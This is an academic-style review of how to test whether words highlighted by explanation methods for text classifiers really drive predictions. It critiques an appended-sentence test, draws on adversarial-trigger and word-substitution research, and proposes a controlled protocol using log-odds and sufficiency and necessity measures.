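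The result for "disappointed" is perhaps the most surprising, since "unsatisfied" expresses almost the same complaint. The two sentences should have had similar effects if the classifier had responded to the customer's dissatisfaction, but one lowered accuracy by 32 points and the other by 2.

### How to read the pairs of numbers

The paper reports each result as a pair, such as "32/2", but labels the pairs inconsistently. The column header calls them drops in percent, while the caption calls them accuracy before and after the change. If the caption is right, "32/2" could mean that the classifier correctly classified 32% of the spam reviews before the sentence was added and 2% afterwards.

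The pairs can't be accuracy before and after the addition, because the first two rows concern the same classifier and the same spam reviews. Their first numbers would have to match, but they are 32 and 60. The pairs also can't be accuracy with the highlighted word and then with the substitute, because the substitutes would then have done more damage, which contradicts Mor and colleagues' conclusion. The procedure they describe, which fits the column header, is to measure a drop, replace the word and measure the drop again. The caption therefore probably means the drop before and after the word is replaced.

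The paper is also unclear about which documents the accuracy covers. It describes a drop in "overall accuracy", but if the figures are drops in percentage points, they must describe only the documents that received the sentence. Adding a sentence to the spam reviews can change only the predictions for those reviews, so a drop of 60 points across the whole collection would require at least 60% of it to be spam. The drop of 52 points for "classic" would likewise require at least 52% of the collection to be genuine reviews, and the two shares would add up to more than 100%.

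Mor and colleagues do not give the classifier's accuracy on these documents before the addition. The drop of 60 points might have left it with 35% or with 20%. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two versions of a sentence, however. If *s*_w is the sentence with the highlighted word, *s*_v the sentence with the substitute, and *O* the set of documents with the opposite label, the difference between the drops is

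$$\left[\text{Acc}(O) - \text{Acc}(O + s_w)\right] - \left[\text{Acc}(O) - \text{Acc}(O + s_v)\right] = \text{Acc}(O + s_v) - \text{Acc}(O + s_w)$$

The original accuracy cancels out, and what remains is the gap in accuracy between two sets of documents that differ in one word.

A drop in accuracy also doesn't always show which class the classifier chose instead. Toy reviews have only two classes, so every new mistake on a spam review is a prediction of "genuine". The tweets' original labels include a neutral class, and Mor and colleagues do not say whether they kept it for this test or whether "opposite" included neutral tweets. If the classifier could predict "neutral", some of the 62-point drop for "support" may come from negative tweets that it classified as neutral.

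### What Mor and colleagues conclude

Mor and colleagues argue that replacing the word should barely affect the classification, so the two versions of a sentence should cause similar drops. But they found that the drops differed by roughly 50 points, and they conclude that their method finds words that are significant for the model.

For the eight words they tested, this is good evidence in one sense of "significant". Adding the word to a document can change the predicted class, and can do so for a large share of the documents with the opposite label. (How much of each drop belongs to the word itself, and whether the classifier relies on it in ordinary documents, are further questions.)

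The evidence for the list as a whole is weaker. The researchers tested eight words from four lists, so most of the forty words in the top tens remain untested. They didn't test lower-ranked words or words from lists that other formulas produce, so the results don't show that the probabilistic score is better than the square root. "Hand" ranks first for positive tweets under both formulas, and "support" ranks tenth under the probabilistic score and twelfth under the square root, so the older formula would have led to much the same experiment.

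The drops also don't confirm the order of the words. "Hand" is first in its list, but the sentence with "support", nine places below it, caused a larger drop. Among the words for spam reviews, "love" is second and "classic" ninth, and the lower-ranked word again had the larger effect. This is only weak evidence against the ranking, because the rest of the sentence differed too. A fair comparison would test each word in the same sentence, or in the same set of sentences.

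### What the test owes to trigger research

Mor and colleagues took the basic design, one text attached to many documents, from Wallace and colleagues, and found effects of similar size. In Wallace and colleagues' test, adding "zoning tapping fiennes" to positive film reviews lowered accuracy by 57 points. The classifiers and collections are too different for a close comparison, but one ordinary word in a readable sentence can evidently have about as large an effect as three words found by a search.

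The appended-text test differs from a trigger search mainly in where its words come from. A trigger search picks words for the harm they do, so a large drop in accuracy shows only that such words exist and that the search can find them. The anchor method picks words without measuring what happens when someone adds them to a document of another class. The test can therefore check a list of highlighted words, because the words could have had no effect, which would have counted against the explanation.

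Mor and colleagues also added complete, hand-written sentences to the end of the reviews, much as Jia and Liang had done with paragraphs, whereas Wallace and colleagues put triggers that didn't need to be grammatical at the front. A sentence is a more natural input for the classifier than a string of unrelated words, but its other words might have an effect of their own. This makes the second measurement necessary, which has no counterpart in the main trigger experiments.

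Mor and colleagues also allowed sentiment words such as "love" and "disappointed", which Wallace and colleagues had excluded from their search. These words are less of a problem in the spam task, since adding a complaint to a spam review does not make it genuine. For the tweets, where the label is the sentiment itself, Mor and colleagues relied on sentences whose meaning they thought should hardly matter.

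### An earlier test on single documents

Before this test, *XPROAX* (2021) presented an explanation method that marks important words in a text and suggests important words that the text lacks. It finds the missing words by generating similar texts. To evaluate the method, the researchers took one document at a time, deleted the words that supported the prediction, inserted words that opposed it, and measured how much the classifier's confidence fell.

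They worried that inserting any strongly worded praise or criticism might have the same effect, so as a baseline they deleted up to three words at random and inserted a random word from the hundred that the classifier associated most strongly with the opposite class. For a neural network that classified short Yelp reviews, confidence fell by an average of 0.83 with their method's words, 0.56 with LIME's and 0.14 with the baseline.

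The baseline has the same purpose as a substitute word but controls for less. It deletes random words instead of the important ones identified by the explanation, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.14 could come from the inserted word, the deletions, or both. The number of changes also differed. Per deletion or insertion, the Yelp network's confidence fell by 0.30 with the new method and by 0.35 with LIME, although the new method produced the larger drop in the other three comparisons.

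Edits of this kind can also change the correct label. In an example from *XPROAX*, the suggested word "definitely" turns "would not recommend" into "would definitely recommend", and the classifier's prediction correctly changes from negative to positive. This change confirms that the edited words matter to the classifier, but a perfectly accurate classifier would also have changed its prediction. Mor and colleagues leave the original document intact, which makes the correct label less likely to change.

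### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the appended-text test on other classifiers or with more words. Mor and colleagues released their experiment code in the repository *alonm16/anchor*. Anyone with a list of highlighted words, a classifier and a labelled collection can do the test by writing the sentences and running the classifier twice for each one.

Later research on anchors has mostly pursued other questions. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) discuss the work of Mor and colleagues only as a way to save time. They point out that this approach lowers the precision required of an anchor and skips some documents, so it doesn't help a user who wants an explanation of one particular prediction. Yu, Liu and Zhang's method stores partial explanations and adapts them to similar documents. They evaluate its speed and how well the anchors keep the prediction unchanged,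 but they don't add the anchor words to other texts.

Timings by Yu and colleagues suggest that slow explanations are one obstacle to extending the test to larger models. The standard anchor method took an average of 513 seconds to explain a single prediction by Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and Yu and colleagues reduced this to 59 seconds. Explaining 10,000 documents one after another would therefore take about 59 days with the standard method and about a week with theirs. Almost all of the test's running time goes into making the list, since each added sentence requires only one more prediction per document.

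*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) concerns another kind of global explanation, which measures how consistently a classifier behaves across all inputs that share certain features, rather than counting anchors in individual documents. Such an explanation can involve several features at once, whereas Mor and colleagues dealt only with single words. They left combinations of words to future work because there would be many more candidates, so there is not yet a comparable list of phrases to test with added sentences.

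## How much of the accuracy drop is due to the highlighted word?

When Mor and colleagues replaced or deleted the highlighted word, the accuracy drop shrank by 30 to 61 percentage points. The choice of word mattered, but the highlighted word may not have caused a drop of that size by itself. For example, the substitute may have had its own effect. Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much a word changes the classifier's output.

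### What remains after subtraction

Naik and colleagues' results with tautologies show why the raw accuracy drop should be compared with the drop from a matched sentence. Subtracting the matched sentence's drop removes the effects that both sentences share, but the result measures the highlighted word's effect only relative to the word that replaced it.

If "usual" has no effect of its own, the 8-point drop that Mor and colleagues measured with it comes from the other words, "It is just a … item", and "small" accounts for 52 of the 60 points lost with the original sentence. But "usual" might push reviews back towards spam. Suppose the other words lower accuracy on spam reviews by 20 points and "usual" recovers 12 of them. The drop would still be 8 points, but "small" would account for only 40 of the 60. Testing a single substitute can't distinguish these cases. If five different substitutes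 all gave drops near 8, it would be unlikely that each happened to cancel part of the sentence's effect.

### Choosing a fair substitute

Some of Mor and colleagues' word pairs are better matched than others. "Love" and "animals" are both possible themes for a game but have little else in common. "Classic" is a word of praise, while "board" only names a type of game. "Back" can mean "support" but is much more common as an adverb, as in "come back", so the classifier may have learned little about the verb.

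"Unsatisfied" is a much rarer word than "disappointed". The classifier may respond to "disappointed" in particular, or to any expression of disappointment that was common enough in the training reviews for it to learn. Testing a common alternative such as "unhappy" would help distinguish these explanations.

Synonyms are often rarer than the words they replace, even when they are chosen at random. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, replaced random words in film reviews with random synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. Even excluding synonyms that never occurred in the training data, a word's typical count there fell from about 2,000 to about 80 (the average natural logarithm of the count fell from 7.6 to 4.4). The replacements lowered the accuracy of a RoBERTa classifier from about 93% to 87%.

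In one example, an attack program replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous" in a favourable review. The classifier had classified the original as positive with 99.9% confidence, but it classified the altered version as negative. WordNet lists each pair of words as synonyms, but few people would use them interchangeably.

People who choose substitutes by hand also tend to pick rarer words, but less so than programs do. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports the fall in word frequency as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the values. It was 0.2 for substitutes chosen by people and at least 0.5 for those chosen by programs. Mor and colleagues chose their substitutes by hand, so the problem may be modest in their test.

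A difference in frequency between the highlighted word and its substitute could distort the comparison in either direction. If the classifier has learned little about a rare substitute, it will cause a small drop and exaggerate the highlighted word's relative effect. If the classifier handles rare words badly, the substitute will cause a large drop and hide part of that effect. Mozes and colleagues limited attacks to equally frequent synonyms, which greatly changed the attacks' success, but this also left fewer synonyms to choose from, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of frequency.

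In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) show how to control word frequency when filling sentence templates. They use the Zipf scale, on which 3 means about one occurrence per million words and each extra point means ten times as many. Their most common words lie between 3.5 and 5.5 and their rarest between 1.2 and 2.2. They look up the exact form that appears in the sentence, so "walk" and "walked" have separate frequencies. A test of a classifier would also need counts from the classifier's training data, because "hand" is presumably more common in tweets about the coronavirus than in English generally.

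Words should be matched on more than frequency. *Quantifying Cognitive Factors in Lexical Decline* (2021), a study of why words fall out of use, pairs each declining word with a stable word of the same part of speech and nearly the same frequency and length, then compares the two. The same design would suit the appended-text test, with the added requirement that the paired words be close in meaning.

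For "hand" and "crude", Mor and colleagues deleted the word instead of replacing it. This shortens the sentence and breaks up the familiar product names "hand sanitizers" and "crude oil". The classifier may respond to "hand sanitizers" without responding to "hand" in other contexts. One could test this by putting "hand" in a sentence about something else and by comparing "hand sanitizers" with "gel sanitizers".

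### When the added text changes the right answer

The added text must also leave the right answer unchanged, as Jia and Liang require. In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) showed that triggers can badly violate this condition in fact-checking. They searched for one-word triggers against a RoBERTa classifier that decides whether Wikipedia evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Wright's thesis, *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language*, also describes the experiment.

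Atanasova and colleagues list the three strongest triggers for each of the six combinations of correct label and target label, and eight of these eighteen triggers are negation words. On supported claims, the classifier's F1 score (a measure of classification performance from 0 to 1) was 0.938 without a trigger. The ten best triggers for turning "supported" into "refuted" lowered it to an average of 0.060. The main text attributes the lowest score, 0.014, to a negation word, but the appendix lists 0.014 for "only" and 0.017 for "nothing".

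Adding "nothing" or "only" can change a claim's correct label. A reader may take "nothing" in front of a supported claim as a denial, in which case the evidence refutes the altered claim. Evidence that Cyprus is a major tourist destination does not support the claim that *only* Cyprus is one. A classifier that changed its prediction in such cases would be right, but its F1 score would fall because the score is based on the original labels.

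Atanasova and colleagues then changed the search to favour words that, according to a second model, left the claim's meaning intact. The average F1 score for the same attack rose from 0.060 to 0.702, so much of the original damage probably came from changes in meaning. Some of the rise may have occurred because the extra requirement makes strong triggers of any kind harder to find. The second model was also unreliable, since the strongest trigger in the new search was "never", which lowered F1 to 0.048 and plainly reverses many claims.

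The same doubt applies to "nobody", which made one of Wallace and colleagues' classifiers label nearly all entailment pairs as contradictions. Atanasova and colleagues argue that triggers for this task change the meaning, so the new prediction is correct. This is plausible for entailment pairs if we read "nobody" as a denial.

It is less convincing for neutral pairs. If a premise doesn't say whether a man is waiting for a friend, a sentence that simply denies he is waiting should still be neutral. But adding "nobody" made the same classifier label 91.54% of neutral pairs as contradictions. Some readers might take "nobody" to deny more than the original sentence asserted, which would justify some of these predictions, but probably not nearly all. Wallace and colleagues report no human labels for the altered pairs, so the share of real errors is unknown.

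Human checks in related research show that the problem is common. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) reports that 378 people gave the dataset's label to 88.8% of unaltered texts but only 71.9% of texts that attack programs had altered. The first figure is the baseline, because people disagree with some labels even on unaltered texts. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people replaced words to make a classifier fail, and independent annotators judged that only 58% of the successful edits kept the original sentiment.

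These rates don't carry over directly to the appended-text test. Adding a sentence leaves the evidence for the original label in place, whereas replacing a word can destroy it, as when an attack described in *TCAB* (2022) changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic" in a negative review. Rates also depend on the instructions and the annotators. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) found that two attack methods preserved the label in 59% and 50% of cases. It points out that there are no standard settings for such checks, so researchers should apply them equally to everything they compare.

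For Mor and colleagues' tweets, changes in the right answer probably explain little of the two accuracy gaps between versions of a sentence. "People should support others more" might make a complaint sound slightly kinder, but "People should back others more" should do the same, and that version barely lowered accuracy. "People shouldn't fret over this crisis" is reassuring, so it gives no good reason to relabel a positive tweet as negative. However, they report no human labels that would confirm this.

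### How accuracy distorts the size of an effect

Accuracy counts only the predictions that cross the boundary between classes. Log-odds show how close each document is to that boundary. If *p* is the probability that a two-class classifier gives to the correct class, the log-odds are

$$\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The prediction is correct when ℓ is above zero and wrong when it is below zero. Suppose an added word lowers ℓ by 1 in every document:

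| Log-odds before | Probability before | Log-odds after | Probability after | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0.62 | −0.5 | 0.38 | becomes wrong |
| +3.0 | 0.95 | +2.0 | 0.88 | stays correct |

In a collection of 100 documents with 60 at +0.5 and 40 at +3, the word changes 60 predictions and accuracy falls by 60 points. In another collection with 10 documents at +0.5 and 90 at +3, accuracy falls by 10 points. The word has the same effect on the classifier's output in both collections, but the accuracy drop is six times as large in the first because more of its documents were close to the boundary.

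This can also exaggerate the difference between two words. In the first collection, a substitute that lowered ℓ by 0.4 would change no predictions, while a highlighted word that lowered it by 0.6 would change 60. The result, "60/0", would make the highlighted word look powerful and the substitute harmless, although their effects on ℓ are fairly similar. It can also hide a difference, since words that lowered ℓ by 1 and by 2.5 would both produce a drop of 60 points.

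Mor and colleagues' large gaps could have arisen this way only if many documents had scores within a narrow range, and it would be a surprising coincidence if this happened for all eight sentences. But they report only accuracy, so their results can't rule it out for any single sentence. The results also can't show whether "support", with a gap of 61 points, has a stronger effect than "disappointed", with a gap of 30, because the two words come from different classifiers and collections.

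Log-odds make such comparisons fairer. In a logistic regression model that uses word counts, adding a word changes the log-odds by the same amount in every document. In a neural network, the change depends on the rest of the text, so the average should come with a measure of how much the change varies. For tweet classification with a neutral class, one could use the log of the ratio of the target class's probability to that of the correct class.

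Accuracy can also stay nearly the same when a model's scores change. When White and Arase replaced common words with very rare ones, seven language models' accuracy at picking the grammatical sentence in a pair fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. But the average log probability per word fell by about 2.6, so each word became roughly thirteen times less probable. Accuracy hardly changed because the rare words made both sentences in each pair less probable.

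### Eight sentences and very short documents

Mor and colleagues do not explain how they chose the eight sentences they report. If they tried several sentences for each word and kept the most effective, the published accuracy drops would be larger than those from typical sentences. There is no evidence that they did this, but selecting the most effective sentences accounted for about ten points of the drop in Jia and Liang's main experiment.

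Rewording a template can change a result even if the meaning stays the same. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded seven templates from a test of gender bias in a sentiment classifier. Thirteen of the 40 new versions led to a different conclusion from the original. Nine no longer showed a statistically significant bias, three showed a significant bias where the original had not, and one reversed the direction of the bias.

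A change from "significant" to "not significant" can reflect a small change in the underlying numbers, but Seshadri and colleagues also found larger changes. In an inference task, the gap between male and female words in how often the classifier predicted "neutral" went from −0.114 to 0.175 when they turned an active sentence into a passive one.

Using thousands of documents gives a precise drop for one sentence but no information about other sentences that could have contained the same word. If Mor and colleagues' eight examples were a random sample of words and sentences, a standard 95% interval for the average difference between the two drops would run from about 39 to 57 points, well above zero despite the small number of examples. But this interval does not account for any selection of the sentences.

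Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan (2025), in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings*, offer a better way to calculate such intervals. They measured gender bias in language models with a mixed model, a statistical model that treats the templates and test words as samples from larger sets. When they repeated an earlier study of 104 nouns, they found a similar average bias, but gender explained only 6% of the variation in scores. An average effect can be real and still account for little of what happens in individual sentences.

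The results also cover only short documents, of at most 200 characters. The added sentences are 24 to 54 characters long, so each makes up 11% to 21% of the lengthened text for a 200-character document, and 19% to 35% for a 100-character one. The same sentences would probably have less influence in longer texts, so a drop of 60 points on short reviews is a poor guide to the effect on a full-page review.

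### A controlled version of the test

The following protocol is a synthesis of the remedies suggested by this research, not a published standard.

1. **Words.** Test every word in the top ten, so that nobody can select the successful ones. Add an equal number of words that the explanation method did not highlight, with the same parts of speech and similar frequencies in the training data. Write down the expected effects in advance, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) does in its tests of language software. Some baseline effect is likely, since adding random web addresses and usernames to tweets changed between 7% and 25% of predictions in that study.
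2. **Templates.** Write at least ten sentences for each part of speech and keep all of them, whatever drops they cause. Use separate documents to try them out.
3. **Substitutes.** Give each highlighted word several substitutes with a similar frequency, length and part of speech. Include some that are close in meaning, to find out whether the classifier responds to the word or to the idea, and some neutral ones, to estimate the effect of the rest of the sentence.
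4. **Position.** Add each sentence at the start of the document and, in a separate run, at the end. Many classifiers ignore text beyond a maximum length, so check that they actually process a sentence at the end of a long document.
5. **Human labels.** Ask several people to label a sample of original documents and both lengthened versions, without telling them which is which. TCAB's method is simple enough to copy: annotators rate sentiment from 1 to 5, and the label counts as preserved if the median rating is on the original side of 3. Exclude templates that often change the label.
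6. **Documents.** Measure the effects on documents that played no part in producing the word list or the sentences. Include longer documents and report the results by length.
7. **Results.** Report the average change in log-odds and its spread, the accuracy drop, and the share of predictions that moved to the class the word is supposed to favour.
8. **Uncertainty.** Calculate intervals that allow for the choice of words and templates as well as documents.

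A mixed model similar to that of Shrestha and colleagues could combine the measurements for highlighted and unhighlighted words:

$$\Delta_{dtw} = \mu + \beta H_w + a_t + b_w + c_d + \varepsilon_{dtw}$$

Here Δ is the fall in the correct class's log-odds when word *w* is added to document *d* in template *t*. *H*_w is 1 for a highlighted word and 0 for an unhighlighted one, and μ is the average fall for unhighlighted words. The terms *a*, *b* and *c* allow for differences between templates, words and documents respectively, and ε is the remaining variation. The model is used to estimate β, the average extra fall from a highlighted word. A fuller model would let β differ between templates, since a word may be influential in some sentences but not others.

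This design needs many more predictions than the original test. Ten highlighted words with three substitutes each, plus ten unhighlighted words, make 50 words. Testing them in ten templates, at two positions, on 500 documents takes 500,000 predictions. This is practical for a model of DeBERTa's size, though it could take a lot of compute for a large language model.

If the unhighlighted words lower the log-odds as much as the highlighted words do, β will be close to zero, even if every highlighted word causes a large drop in accuracy. The explanation method would then have highlighted influential words, but they would be no more influential than similar words it did not highlight.

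## Does a drop show that the classifier uses the word on ordinary text?

When Mor and colleagues added "It is just a small item" to spam reviews, the classifier began to label many of them genuine. It doesn't follow that "small" is why the classifier labels ordinary reviews genuine. That claim is about what the classifier would do with reviews that already contain "small" if the word were missing. Adding a word can have a large effect even when removing it has almost none, and the reverse also happens.

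### Sufficiency and necessity

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, took two quantities from the theory of causation and applied them to words and labels. Let *x*_i be the word at position *i* of a text, *x*_−i the rest of the text, and *Y*(*X*_i = *x*_i) the label the text would have with that word in that position. The probability of sufficiency of the word for a label *y* is

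$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \;\big|\; X_i \neq x_i,\ X_{-i} = x_{-i},\ Y \neq y\big)$$

This starts with a text that lacks the word and has some other label, and gives the chance that putting the word in produces *y*. The probability of necessity starts with a text that has both the word and the label, and gives the chance that changing the word removes the label:

$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \;\big|\; X_i = x_i,\ X_{-i} = x_{-i},\ Y = y\big)$$

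Necessity and sufficiency both depend on the rest of the text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over many texts. The phrase "the movie is brilliant" has high sufficiency for a positive label, because adding it to a neutral review will probably make the review positive. In natural language inference, "not" has high necessity for contradiction but low sufficiency. Removing "not" from "The differential will not grow" stops it from contradicting a premise about growth, but many sentences with "not" don't contradict their premise. The film title "Titanic" is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive label, even if most reviews that mention it are favourable.

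To estimate necessity, Joshi and colleagues hid the feature in a random sample of 20 examples, had a language model fill the gap with something else, and labelled the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap and 0 for punctuation. These are rough because the sample was small, but the estimate for punctuation is far below the other two.

These definitions concern the correct label and would be the same if no classifier existed. To describe a classifier *f*, one can replace the label with the prediction:

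$$\mathrm{Suf}(w,c) = P\big(f(d + w) = c \;\big|\; w \notin d,\ f(d) \neq c\big)$$

$$\mathrm{Nec}(w,c) = P\big(f(d - w) \neq c \;\big|\; w \in d,\ f(d) = c\big)$$

Here *d* is a document drawn from a collection, *d* + *w* is *d* with the word *w* added, and *d* − *w* is *d* with *w* removed or changed.

A word's necessity and sufficiency should be roughly the same for a good classifier as for the task. As Joshi and colleagues point out, a prediction should depend on "not" when the right answer does, so high necessity is not a fault in that case. A word that has much higher sufficiency for the classifier than for the label is more suspicious. Adding "small" to a spam review almost never makes the review genuine, yet it often changed the prediction.

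In research on explanations, "sufficiency" often refers to a different measurement, which is how confident the classifier remains when everything except the highlighted words is deleted. A word may score well on that measurement because the evidence for other classes has been deleted, yet fail to change the prediction for a document full of such evidence.

### How close the two tests come

Appending a sentence to documents of the opposite class tests sufficiency only approximately, because the sentence adds other words too and some of the documents may already contain the highlighted word. The accuracy drop is also measured over all the documents tested, rather than only those the classifier got right before the addition. Suppose the classifier originally got 95% of the spam reviews right. A drop of 60 points means that at least 60 of every 95 correct predictions changed, or 63%. If it began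 at 80%, at least 75% changed. Because the starting accuracy is unknown, the drops reported by Mor and colleagues give only a lower limit on the share of correct predictions that changed.

Deleting a word from documents that contain it approximately measures the word's necessity. The AOPC score measures this less directly, because it covers a whole list of words and includes documents that contain none of them. To measure the necessity of "small", one would delete only that word from the documents that contain it and count the predictions that change.

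### Both measurements on hate-speech classifiers

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, measured both quantities for words that name a group of people. A sentence can mention Muslims without being hateful, so "Muslims" should have low sufficiency for a prediction of hate. Its necessity should be fairly high, because a hostile sentence counts as hate speech only if it has a protected target, which "I hate oranges" lacks.

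They began with plainly hateful test sentences that the classifier had recognised as hateful. To measure necessity, they hid the group word, sometimes along with other words, had a language model fill the gaps, and counted how often the prediction changed. To measure sufficiency, they kept the group word, replaced other parts of the sentence, and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. They had trained the language model only on inoffensive text, because otherwise it might have generated hateful text around the group word, and the test would have attributed the resulting prediction to the group word.

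They tested six BERT classifiers trained on three collections of posts (Founta, Davidson and Vidgen, named after their creators) labelled for either hate or abuse in general. They then checked how often each classifier wrongly flagged neutral or friendly statements about the same groups. The table gives five of the twelve results.

| Training data and label | Group word | Necessity | Sufficiency | Harmless statements flagged |
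|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | women | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2% |
| Founta, hate | Muslims | 0.89 | 0.81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | Muslims | 0.65 | 0.82 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | Muslims | 0.83 | 0.41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | women | 0.96 | 0.71 | 36% |

In the Founta hate classifier, the two words had similar necessity but very different sufficiency, and the word with higher sufficiency had the higher error rate. The same pattern held across all twelve results. The five with the highest sufficiency (0.74 to 0.88) had error rates of 78% or more, and the five with the lowest (0.21 to 0.43) had error rates of 31% or less.

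Low necessity went with a different mistake, flagging hostile remarks about objects such as cauliflower. The Founta abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both group words and flagged 37% of these remarks. The Vidgen hate classifier had the highest necessity and flagged none of them.

A single importance score can hide this difference. SHAP gave "Muslims" nearly the same average score in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers, 0.39 and 0.37, although one flagged 78% of harmless statements about Muslims and the other 22%.

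These results are the best reason to care about sufficiency for its own sake, since it predicted which classifiers would wrongly flag harmless statements. But those statements came from short templates, such as "I love" followed by the name of a group, so the experiment doesn't show how many predictions on real posts depended on the word.

### A classifier for which the tests agree

In the simplest kind of classifier, adding and removing a word are exact opposites. Let *n*_w(*d*) be the number of times word *w* occurs in document *d*, β_w the weight of the word and *b* a constant. A linear word-count model computes the score

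$$s(d) = b + \sum_{w} \beta_w\, n_w(d)$$

and predicts the target class if the score is above zero. Adding one occurrence of *w* gives *s*(*d*) + β_w, whatever the rest of the document says. Removing one occurrence gives *s*(*d*) − β_w. If two added sentences differ only in that one has *w* where the other has *v*, their scores differ by β_w − β_v in every document. Both tests therefore recover the same weight, and either could stand in for the other.

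This agreement applies to scores, not to the number of changed predictions. If β_w is positive, adding the word changes the prediction for documents with scores above −β_w and no higher than zero. Removing one occurrence changes it for documents that contain the word and have scores above zero and no higher than β_w. For example, if a word has a weight of 2 and the documents without it mostly score −1, adding it changes most of their predictions. If the documents with it mostly score 3, removing one occurrence changes hardly any. Sufficiency would then be high and necessity low, even though the weight is the same.

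The derivation also requires the model to use raw word counts. If the model divides the counts by document length, adding a sentence reduces the contribution of every word already there.

### A classifier for which they disagree

Neural networks respond to combinations of words, and a single combination is enough to separate the two tests. Suppose a toy classifier calls a review negative if its score is below zero and positive otherwise. "Good" adds 2 to the score and "waste" subtracts 3. When "not" comes directly before "good", the pair contributes −2 in place of the usual +2. "Zoning" subtracts 5, although it never occurs in the data. All other words count for nothing. The classifier has labelled a hundred reviews of four kinds:

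| Review | Number | Score | Prediction | Score without "not" | Score without "waste" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good game | 50 | +2 | positive | | |
| not good | 30 | −2 | negative | +2 (changes) | |
| waste of money | 10 | −3 | negative | | 0 (changes) |
| not good, a waste | 10 | −5 | negative | −1 (stays) | −2 (stays) |

An appended-text test would use the fifty positive reviews. Adding "What a waste" to "good game" lowers the score to −1, and adding a sentence with "zoning" lowers it to −3, so the classifier labels every review negative in either case. Adding "It was not a gift" leaves the score at +2, because "not" affects the score only in front of "good".

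| Word | Positive reviews that change after the addition | Negative reviews containing the word | Of these, reviews that change after deletion | Share of all 50 negative predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| waste | 50 of 50 | 20 | 10 | 20% |
| zoning | 50 of 50 | 0 | none | 0% |
| not | 0 of 50 | 40 | 30 | 60% |

Removing "not" would reverse 60% of the classifier's negative predictions, and none of its negative predictions depend on "zoning". An analyst with only the appended-text results, however, would rank "waste" and "zoning" highest and dismiss "not".

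The result for "not" also holds only for one sentence. If the analyst put "not" directly before "good game", all fifty reviews would turn negative. Finding no drop therefore shows only that the word had no effect in that sentence and position. Negation is a real example of this. In Eisenstein's reviews, the effect of "wasn't" depends entirely on the adjective after it.

"Zoning" is the more serious problem. Changing its weight from −5 to 0 leaves the scores of all hundred reviews unchanged, because none of them contains the word, but it reduces the appended-text drop from 100 points to zero. Two classifiers can therefore behave identically on all ordinary text and give opposite results on the test, so the size of the drop alone can't show how a classifier treats ordinary text.

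Many words can change a real classifier's prediction. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) calculated a "flip capability" for each word in the vocabulary of BERT classifiers. This is the share of correctly classified sentences that become wrong when the word replaces some other word, at whichever position works. They report that 95% of words had a flip capability of at least 6.5%. In a vocabulary of about 30,000, that is more than 28,000 words, and most of them can't each account for a substantial share of ordinary predictions. The measure can overstate a word's own effect, because the change may come from removing an important word such as "great". Even so, being able to change some predictions is a weak reason to call a word important.

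### Where deletion fails

Deleting one word at a time can also miss words that the classifier uses. In the toy collection, ten reviews say "not good, a waste". The classifier still labels them negative if either "not" or "waste" is deleted, but labels them positive if both are. Several words of praise in one review can each have low necessity for the same reason, as Zhou and Shah point out in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022). *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026), which scored the removal of single words from court opinions, acknowledges that it could not have found combinations of words that matter only when all of them are removed.

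Longer texts can be quite redundant. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) removed from film reviews the 10% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest, and the classifier's confidence in its original prediction still averaged 77.7%. This average seems to include a random-highlight baseline, which would raise it. For LIME alone, confidence fell by 0.38, compared with 0.01 for the random highlights.

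Deletion also can't reveal that a classifier depends on a word's absence. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) describes texts in which one class always contains the name "John" and the other has a random word in its place. A model can learn the task perfectly, but texts in the second class contain no telltale word to highlight or delete. An appended-text test would probably expose the rule, since adding "John" to those texts should change their class.

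### Texts unlike the training data

"Zoning" can have any weight in the toy classifier because no review contains it. Real tests have the same problem whenever they use out-of-distribution inputs, which are texts unlike those the classifier was trained on.

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) think it is clear why such a prediction changes for a single trained model, since the experimenter changed certain words and the output changed. They therefore disagree with the usual complaint that one can't tell whether the cause was missing information or strange text. They object instead that people expect an explanation to tell them what the model learned from its data. On kinds of input that were absent from training, the output may depend on the model's random initial weights and on settings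 its developers chose. They call such explanations socially misaligned, because they communicate something other than what people take them to mean.

They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a prediction, someone replaces the word with BERT's blank marker and measures how much the prediction changes. The marker never occurred in the training data, so the data did not determine the model's prediction for it. Every explanation therefore compares the prediction for a word with an arbitrary one.

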